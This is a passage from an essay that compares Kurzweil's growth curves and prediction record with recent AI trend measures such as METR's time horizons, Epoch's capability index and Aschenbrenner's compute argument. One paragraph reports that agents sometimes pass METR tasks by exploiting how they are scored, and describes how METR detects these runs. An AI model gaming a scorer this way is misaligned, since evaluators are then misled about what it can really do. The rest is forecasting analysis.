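| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

In this revision, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by about half from METR's earlier figure of 2.3 hours, while GPT-4's fell by a third or more. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new set of tasks and random noise in the runs, and to a lesser extent to its switch to different testing software.

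METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in regularization, which keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are few. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the effect on recent models at up to 20 per cent, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours. An error of this size moves a forecast by only three to eight weeks. The width of the interval is a larger problem, because the upper end is four doublings above the lower.

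In May METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 16 hours or more and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* had already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. When a model passes almost every task, the results can establish that its horizon is long but not how long.

### How much the fitting window matters

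METR reports three doubling times, each from a fit that goes back a different distance. The table projects each one forward from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | January 2030 |
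| From 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Depending on the rate used, the same chart therefore gives dates up to 13 months apart for the working month and up to 26 months apart for the working year. METR's interval for the middle rate, 107 to 161 days, does not include either of the other two rates.

A single exponential would have about the same doubling time in every window, so the table is some evidence that progress sped up. METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that was before most of the faster years. METR rejects a logistic curve because it sees no sign of slowing, and because fitting a logistic only to the early part of the curve can give very different ceilings. Modis's curves have the same problem.

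A plausible cause of a change around 2024 is that companies began to train models with much more reinforcement learning and let them reason at length before answering. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts the faster rate but predicts a return to a slower one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the total. It also notes that METR had only six models to support its original remark that growth might have sped up.

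Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the same chart in August 2025 to estimate a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. He had taken seriously some arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5 fell well short. Cotra, who now works at METR, erred in the other direction. She published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January 2026, and within weeks she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that those for software engineering "already feel much too conservative".

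For forecasts of about a year, a doubling time of about four months seems most sensible. It is close to the middle row and has the trend reaching one working month in about May 2027. For longer forecasts, choosing a window means guessing whether the causes of the recent speed will last.

### The objections to METR's chart

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those; the rest have estimated times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

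Such errors shift the whole line without changing its slope, much like the misplaced axis on Nordhaus's graph. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, as it would if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to settle this.

**Human time as a scale of difficulty.** In *The latest AI scaling graph - and why it hardly makes sense* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that tasks that take people equally long can differ enormously in difficulty for a machine. METR's own data partly support this. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

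In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises almost linearly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a tenfold increase. This is a reason to distrust the fastest doubling time, because it is fitted to data starting in 2024, and the leading models early that year had horizons of a few minutes, within the easier range. Models have since progressed quickly through the harder range too, so the easier range can't explain all of the speed.

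**The 50 per cent bar.** Marcus has also complained that people quote the horizon as if models did such tasks reliably, when it only requires them to succeed half the time. An employer would rarely accept that. METR answers that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could ruin the result. It also says the 50 and 80 per cent trends rise at similar rates. That is a good reply about the growth rate, but the 80 per cent horizon is still shorter, so a forecaster who needs that reliability has to start about two doublings lower.

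An agent can sometimes pass a task by cheating, which means exploiting the way METR scores it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and decide how to score them. METR also removed or changed tasks that were easy to cheat on. Undetected cheating makes the measured time horizon too long, but counting every cheat as a failure can make it too short, since some of those agents could have solved the task honestly.

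METR's tasks are mostly software work, drawn from programming, machine learning and computer security, and each has clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR acknowledges that real jobs are messier and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to span several powers of ten.

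Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tests the chart against records of work inside AI companies. He finds that agents complete 80 per cent of tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that convert test scores into METR's horizon are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and he finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

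These are the most important data against the chart, though the gap looks largest at the 80 per cent success threshold. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so the horizon for OpenAI's own research at the 50 per cent threshold is roughly two to three hours. That is at least five times shorter than METR's figure for Mythos Preview, a serious gap but much smaller than 33-fold. Success on real work seems to depend heavily on the kind of task, whatever its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. An average over such different tasks rarely reaches 80 per cent.

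Growth was also faster at this lower success threshold. In March the agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. The horizon at that level of success therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's slowest trend. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed the tasks they hand over.

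METR has begun to change its tasks in response to such problems. On 20 November 2026, its researchers published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The exponential trend continues on tasks where a computer can check success, but models lag on work that takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

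METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier clearly below it. But two ratings a year apart are too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

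The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times altogether. Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and assumes that each model has one level of ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a·(C − D)))

The method finds the values that best fit all the scores. Examiners use similar methods to compare students who took different exams. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share hardly any useful tests, since the old ones are too easy for the new model, but a chain of models and tests in between connects them.

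Epoch AI's capability scale has an arbitrary unit, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. GPT-4 was at about 126 in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model at 167 in September 2026. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024.

A straight line on this index can correspond to exponential growth in another measure. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures rely on tests with answers that a computer can check. Forecasters also extrapolate the rule beyond the tasks it was based on to estimate horizons above METR's 16-hour limit. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization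 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

In November 2026 Anthropic's capability index became the main evidence that AI is speeding up its own progress. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their main figures. Capabilities on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR estimated that growth was about 2 times as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and felt sure that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

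If that is right, it is the first measured sign of the upward bend that Kurzweil's feedback requires. But the bend depends on which models are included in the fit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The steeper line appears when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR also warned that the index covers work that is easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later rise.

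OpenAI's figures show far less acceleration. Its internal version of the index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's version. The periods and indices differ, but the contrast fits Naam's point that Anthropic had been behind and was partly catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the speed-up.

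Outsiders can't settle this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, now at Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

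### "Straight lines on a graph"

The modern argument closest to Kurzweil's is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought it strikingly plausible that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He wrote that this required believing only "in straight lines on a graph", not in science fiction.

Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. Larger training runs added about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about another half. He also added gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing obstacles that keep a model from using its abilities, for example by giving it tools and time to think. He judged that these gains had taken models from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 in 2019 to that of a smart high-school student with GPT-4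 in 2023. He expected three to six more orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about five, and therefore another jump in ability of the same size.

After that, millions of automated researchers might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. The argument has the same four steps as the older one, from the measured trend to the feedback. The school ages mark levels of capability, as insect, mouse and human brains do on Kurzweil's chart.

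Unlike Kurzweil, Aschenbrenner didn't think the trend could continue for decades, because the size of the economy limits spending on chips and electricity. He expected AI either to reach AGI within about a decade or to progress much more slowly after that. He also said a shortage of training data could stop the trend early.

So far the trends have held. Alexander reports that effective compute is growing 10.7-fold a year, almost exactly one order of magnitude. Unhobbling happened too, as companies turned chatbots into agents that reason and use tools. METR estimated a time horizon of about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model when Aschenbrenner wrote, and 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview less than two years later, at least a 160-fold rise.

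The conversion from compute to school ages has been less accurate. School ages imply that abilities grow together, as they roughly do in children. Today's models complete programming tasks that take an expert a day, yet METR's staff could not use any of the tests the models designed. Researchers at OpenAI told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models. A single school age cannot describe a system with such uneven abilities. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it has not yet failed, but its success depends more on whether models can do work that requires judgment than on another tenfold increase in compute.

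### Old and new curves compared

The table sets the newer curves beside Kurzweil's.

| | Kurzweil's computing per dollar | Epoch AI's training compute | METR's time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index | Aschenbrenner's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Operations used to train a model | Human time for tasks a model completes half the time | Combined score on many benchmarks | Training compute times algorithmic efficiency |
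| Choice of data | 49 machines he selected | Hundreds of models, with a separate trend for the largest | 228 tasks, mostly software; leading models | Benchmark scores | A few OpenAI models and published growth rates |
| Stated uncertainty | R² of the fit | A factor of 3 to 10 or more per model | An interval per model and per doubling time | An interval per model | 3 to 6 powers of ten |
| Years extrapolated | 44, to 2045 | About 6, to 2030 | Usually 1 to 5 | Few | About 3.5, to the end of 2027 |
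| Proposed cause | Each generation of technology helps build the next | Budgets, better chips, longer runs | Better reasoning, tool use and recovery from mistakes | None built in | Budgets, algorithms, unhobbling |
| Link to intelligence | Operations per second in a brain | Scaling laws or a biological anchor | Direct for well-defined software work | Direct for tests, with no human level marked | School ages |

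Because the newer forecasters publish their data and error bars, outsiders such as Fithian and ErnestScribbler could rework METR's numbers within months. The forecasters also measure ability directly in two of the four new curves, so they no longer need to guess how many operations a brain performs. They still have to guess how far success on checkable tasks carries over to everything else.

Forecasts from today's trend lines reach far fewer years ahead than Kurzweil's, but they also rest on shorter records. Kurzweil extended about a century of data by 44 years, less than half its length. METR's full series, which starts in 2019, reaches tasks that take a person a working year in 2030 if it is extended by a little over half its length. The faster trend, fitted to data from 2024 to early 2026, reaches the same point in November 2027 if it is extended by nearly its full length. By Farmer and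 Lafond's formula, when a trend is extended by about its own length, error in the estimated slope adds as much uncertainty as all future surprises combined.

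## The charge of pseudo-science and the record of predictions

Some of Kurzweil's critics said that his work was not science, or that it was religion presented as science. Some objected to how he handled definitions, data and errors, others objected to the promise of immortality, and others complained that his predictions were too loose to prove wrong. This last charge is the most serious, because researchers can correct careless work but can't check a claim that fits every possible result.

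### Who made the charge

In 2006, Modis wrote that Kurzweil and other singularitarians were practising a kind of "para-science". He said their work lacked four habits of real science: a focus on natural laws, precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. His criticism included *The Singularity Is Near*, which he called one of the most serious publications on the subject.

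In *Scientific American*'s *Singularity Schtick*, John Horgan, the journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky, wrote of a Singularity "cult" and made clear that the word was his own. He was responding to a recent *New York Times* article about Kurzweil, which was long and friendly and listed his prominent admirers. Horgan wrote that he also knew smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith didn't make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which he described as "a revival meeting for the faithful".

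*IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineering association, published a special report on the subject in June 2008. According to the press release, published by Nanowerk (2008), the editors invited about half a dozen people who had worked on related subjects, most of whom had not taken a public position for or against. The editors themselves were hardly neutral, since the release contains the phrases "singularity dogma" and, in describing the idea, "loopy glory". According to a blog post, *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), the contributors included Vinge, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

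Glenn Zorpette's introduction in IEEE Spectrum, *Waiting for the Rapture*, describes a "creed" whose believers hope to upload their consciousness into computers and never face death. Horgan's article in the same magazine, *The Consciousness Conundrum*, argues that the brain is far too complex for anyone to replicate in a computer soon. He concluded that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision", a line quoted on Andrew Sullivan's blog. He borrowed "the rapture for nerds" from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod, a reference to the Christian belief that Jesus will take the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) called the singularity story "sweeping, dramatic, simple" and wrong, and suggested that its boldness makes people less likely to doubt it.

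The editors accepted more of the forecast than this language suggests. They expected computers to become "stupendously powerful" and electronics to begin to merge with biology. They objected mainly to the fixation on avoiding death.

### Errors of method

Modis was right about definitions, because Kurzweil gives no measurement that would show his Singularity had begun. The scope of his law is also unclear. Kurzweil (2010) says in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that the law applies only to information technologies. When critics noted that razors had gone from one blade to two to four and asked where the eight-blade razors were, he replied that shavers "are not (yet) an information technology".

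He gives a sensible reason for restricting the law to information technologies, which is that storing or sending a bit takes almost no material resources. But it remains unclear when a technology has become an information technology. If one fails to improve exponentially, a defender of the law can say that it isn't an information technology yet.

Modis was also right about uncertainty. Kurzweil gave no range of error for his projections, though he called the growth of computing per dollar "perfectly smooth" and the trends in information technology "amazingly precise". By the end of 2025, the projection from his 2001 formula was about a thousand times too high. If he had stated a range, readers could have judged whether a gap of that size refuted the formula.

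The complaint about unchecked data is weaker, since Kurzweil disclosed several possible errors in his endnotes. The complaint about natural laws is also weaker if Modis meant the logistic curve, which he applied to nearly everything.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a study of five well-known forecasts, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who had endorsed the law of accelerating returns. They also applied what they call a counterfactual resiliency check, considering whether the law would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or billions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a second, worse Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance.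 Anyone who believes that the law fixes the pace of evolution and technology has to deny that such events would have mattered. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that the law is best seen as "a literary device rather than a valid scientific theory".

The growth of computing over the past fifty years passes the same check much more easily. It has already continued through several changes of hardware, so it is hard to imagine a history in which technological civilization carried on but computing didn't improve exponentially.

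This check seriously weakens the chart of milestones, which depends on the dates. It has little effect on the simpler claim that each stage of technology supplies tools for the next, since that could be true even if everything had happened a billion years later.

### Rapture and immortality

Kurzweil's stated goals invite the religious comparison. Horgan quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that Kurzweil intends to live for hundreds of years and to resurrect the dead, including his father. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess compares Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Bess says all three see history as a single process growing toward a goal, as an acorn grows into an oak. He thinks this view leaves out tragedy, such as a nuclear war over Cuba that could have ended the process in October 1962.

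The resemblance to religion doesn't show that the forecast is false, because whether a computer can do a scientist's work in 2029 doesn't depend on why anyone hopes it will. But hope can bias a date. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so the event he longs for falls just within the longest life he could reasonably plan on, which is a good reason to check his dates carefully. Hope can't fully explain early dates, though, because Joy also expected sufficiently powerful machines by about 2030, and the prospect frightened him.

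The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a more mixed verdict in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He too wrote of a "Singulatarian religion", but he thought it deserved an answer because nothing in known physics rules out the "Rapture of the Nerds". He found Kurzweil a humane idealist, and agreed with him that abolishing death would be good and that there is nothing wrong with using technology to overcome nature. He also thought people would have to grant rights to machines that asked for them with originality and wit.

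Aaronson disagreed about the timing. He argued that researchers can't yet answer far easier questions that they would have to settle before building human-level AI. In his field, a clear problem can stay unsolved for decades, which makes him wary of estimating when anyone will solve a hard one. He added that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

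He also doubted that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. Above a fairly low threshold, any computer can simulate any other, though the simulation may run faster or slower. So people might still understand the history such minds made if they could follow it in extreme slow motion.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. His reply has held up better than Aaronson's guess. Nobody has built human-level AI, but programs can now finish a day of an expert's programming work, which makes a wait of many centuries seem unlikely.

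### Can anyone test the claims?

Bess calls grand accounts of history such as Kurzweil's "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", because nobody can stand outside history and see how it ends. This is a fair criticism of the claim that intelligence will one day fill the universe, but predictions with numbers and dates can be tested. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that a top supercomputer would perform 20 million billion operations a second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine in the world reached about an eighth of that speed. Kurzweil pointed out that IBM was already building a machine of the predicted speed. IBM planned to start it up in 2012, about three years later than he had predicted.

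Kurzweil claims to have a tested theory, with "a public track record of more than a quarter of a century". His best example is his prediction in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. Chess suited his method unusually well because a faster computer can examine more moves.

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, was less impressed by the record. His 2010 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, examined Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 prediction that people would use portable computers to reach international networks of information. France had been handing out free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up telephone numbers and talk to strangers. Rennie thought that Kurzweil's clearest successes often lacked originality, and that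 most of his other predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

One of Rennie's examples is from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, embedded in clothing and writing images directly onto the retina. Read literally, this was false. If Kurzweil meant that phones and tablets would take over many of the computer's jobs, such devices were already on sale when he spoke. Another example is a bold forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for which Kurzweil takes no responsibility. An invented interviewer from the future tells him that drugs that stop tumours from growing blood vessels have eliminated most cancers as major killers, and he answers that he wasn't willing to predict that.

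Kurzweil treats dates loosely too. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges in written conversation that it is human. In a film Kurzweil made, the machine fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil writes that he would then lose the bet, but his vision of the future would be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries.

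That is a reasonable answer to someone who says it will never happen, but it fits badly with the purpose of his theory, which he developed to find the right year to launch a product. Most of the dispute exists because he didn't say in 1999 how many years late a prediction could be and still count as correct.

Vinge's own warning sign, a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s, has a similar weakness, because whether it appeared depends on the measure used. Computing power per dollar kept growing, but processor clock speeds, which a reader in 1993 might well have had in mind, stopped rising in the mid-2000s.

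### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, organized the most careful check of Kurzweil's record. He divided the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer received the statements in random order and judged at least ten, and one judged all 172. They counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. Armstrong's post *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports their results and those of a second group from the volunteering website Youtopia. He and his co-authors trust the second group less because its members didn't work under blinded or randomized conditions.

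In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made more than 3,000 judgments on 105 statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* summarizes the results. The table compares the three gradings with Kurzweil's own.

| Predictions and graders | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
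|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, Kurzweil (147 statements) | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| For 2009, Armstrong's nine volunteers (172) | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| For 2009, Youtopia volunteers (172) | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019, Armstrong's 34 volunteers (105) | 24% | 10% | 67% |

In the first grading, 27 per cent of judgments were "true" without qualification and 32 per cent were "false". For the 2019 predictions, the figures were 12 and 52 per cent. His accuracy was much lower at twenty years than at ten, as one would expect from Farmer and Lafond's work on forecast errors.

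Armstrong and colleagues call 42 per cent impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. They may be right, but the percentage alone isn't enough to tell. Volunteers for the second grading, described in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, had instructions to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The statement they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Measuring foresight would require grading other forecasts from 1999 in the same way. A useful comparison would be a few hundred copies of the book in which readers had marked the predictions that seemed right, as a commenter under Armstrong's post remembered doing in high school.

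### Why Kurzweil's own score is so much higher

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied, with some justification, that nobody should judge a list of 108 predictions by picking out seven, and he scored himself 102 out of 108. By October he had counted 147 predictions in the same book, and he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" mostly meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a couple of years.

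Leniency about dates explains little of the gap. His score would still be 78 per cent if all 12 of the "essentially correct" predictions were counted as wrong, and Armstrong's volunteers also allowed two extra years.

Most of the difference comes from how he reads the words. He marked these predictions correct or essentially correct:

- Most portable computers have no keyboard. Kurzweil counts music players and cameras as portable computers.
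- People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counts the printer on the desk, and the several processors inside a single device.
- Many flying weapons are the size of small birds or smaller. The drone he names as in use by the American military has a wingspan of four and a half feet, and the one he describes as the size of a small bird was still in development.

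He also insisted that three-dimensional chips were already in common use. Rennie cites a 2008 market survey that forecast they would make up only about 6 per cent of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

Some of his readings are fair. A smartphone is effectively a personal computer, and a forecaster in 1999 couldn't have known what it would be called. But Armstrong had asked his volunteers to judge whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999. Someone who invested in glasses that project images into the eye would have lost money, even though a few military units had them.

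The two sides also divided the text differently. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Splitting a prediction can raise his score, as in this case, but it can also lower it, because four statements that depend on one failed technology count as four errors.

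Commenters also suggested that the volunteers may have known too little about the latest products. That could account for some of the false verdicts, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 percentage points, particularly as the 2020 volunteers agreed with one another fairly well. Their answers to a typical statement differed by about one point on the five-point scale.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the predictions were good enough to support Kurzweil's basic model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially. But they also conclude that he is not learning much from his mistakes, since he scores himself at 86 per cent when others give him 42. They therefore advise paying more attention to the trend than to his judgment of what will follow from it, which seems right.

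### Hardware, software, society and medicine

These totals cover very different subjects. Kurzweil did best on the overall growth of computing, though even there he expected too much. He was much less reliable on the form the hardware would take. He expected carbon nanotube chips by 2019, but they had not replaced silicon. He did worst on virtual reality. All the graders agreed that phone calls in 2019 did not routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and that no fully convincing "tactile environment" was widely available.

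Kurzweil's software forecasts were better. A commenter under *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that several of them, such as live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation, came true only shortly before the deadline. The methods available in 1999 gave little reason to expect them. The commenter thought most people in 1999 would also have dismissed his prediction that massively parallel neural networks would be widely used.

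Predictions about society depend on laws, habits and budgets as well as technology. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 software would do most of the teaching in schools, while teachers looked after motivation and well-being. He expected cars to drive themselves on intelligent highways. He also forecast that the American economy would grow continuously until 2019, which the 2008 recession disproved. He correctly predicted that privacy would remain a major political issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption, because databases would record almost everything people did.

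Kurzweil argued that medicine had just become an information technology and so would now progress exponentially too. He cited the Human Genome Project, in which the amount of data doubled and the cost halved each year from 1990. Horgan countered with reports that the genome had produced few medical benefits ten years after the first draft, and that attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease had mostly failed. The cost of reading a genome did fall exponentially, but cures did not follow at the same rate. Kurzweil had measured an input and assumed that the result would improve as quickly, as he did when he inferred intelligence from computing power.

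### The dates still open

As of the end of 2026, two of the old dates have not passed. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test and so, in his view, match human intelligence. He and Kapor negotiated detailed rules for their bet on this, so a chatbot that fools people in a short conversation wouldn't settle it.

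Kurzweil's and Vinge's dates are both still possible. METR's trends reach tasks that take a person a working year between November 2027 (the fastest trend) and January 2030 (the slowest), and Cotra's calculation with corrected growth rates gives dates around 2030 for several of its anchors. But models remain much weaker at work that takes judgment than at work a computer can check, and Anthropic says that no system can yet design its own successor. Vinge's date is harder to meet, because he expected minds beyond the human level only a year after Kurzweil expects minds equal to it.

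Kurzweil's record suggests that he may be early. AI chips are nine or ten years behind his formula, and a ten-year delay would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039. If developments instead take twice as long as he predicted, counting from his 1999 book, the date becomes 2059. Both corrections assume that AI will lag behind his predictions as virtual reality and cancer medicine have, but he has done better on software than on those. Even if he is ten years early, he will have been far closer than Aaronson, who doubted in the same post that the Singularity would come before 2300.

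### Right for the wrong reason

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance. Both predictions were false that year but came true for a while in 2020, when a pandemic closed schools and offices. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person. Armstrong told the graders to ignore the effects of the pandemic. Otherwise they would have credited Kurzweil's model with the effects of an unrelated event.

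Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI in 2029 could succeed in the same way. He reached the date by assuming that computing per dollar would follow his formula and that researchers would get the software by copying the brain. Computing per dollar has fallen about a thousand times short of the formula, and developers have built their AI systems without copying the brain. They made up for the shortfall by spending far more than the $1,000 on which he based his comparison with the brain. If they reach human-level AI in 2029, the date will be right because large errors in his reasoning happened to cancel out.

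A correct date would still be some evidence for Kurzweil's method. Suppose a sound method would come within three years of the truth half the time, and a random guess from the twenty-first century would do so 7 per cent of the time. A date that close is then about seven times as likely from a sound method as from a random guess. A reader who had given Kurzweil's method a 5 per cent chance of being sound should raise that to about 27 per cent. But this calculation assumes the reader knows only that the date was right. Anyone who also knows how the hardware and the brain scans turned out has much better evidence about the method.

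One correct date is also weak evidence for a forecaster's method when many people have named dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, Moravec chose 2010 and later 2040, the young Yudkowsky chose 2021, and Cotra's median was about 2050. If ten people name dates five years apart, one of them will be within two and a half years of any event in the half-century those dates cover, whatever their methods. If human-level AI arrived later than forecast, that would be equally weak evidence about the hardware trend, because computing per dollar could keep doubling every 1.7 years through 2029 and beyond while researchers still lacked some idea that human-level AI requires.

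## How that reputation affects trust in AI safety graphs

Kurzweil's mistakes are a good reason to doubt his next forecast, but they count against a graph by METR or Epoch AI only if something connects that graph with his work. Critics have suggested that the same circle of people is behind both, and that today's forecasters make the same inference he did. Critics can also point out a graph's own faults, such as badly chosen tasks, without mentioning Kurzweil.

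Each argument needs its own evidence. Biographies and grant records can show that two groups overlap, for example, but not that a doubling time is wrong.

### Gebru and Torres on a shared movement

The best-known argument about people comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they treat as one bundle:

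- transhumanism, the project of radically enhancing human beings with technology
- Extropianism, the first organized form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, whose followers also want to colonize space and re-engineer the universe
- rationalism, the effort to make human reasoning as good as possible
- effective altruism, whose members use data to decide where money does the most good
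- longtermism, a concern above all with humanity's distant future

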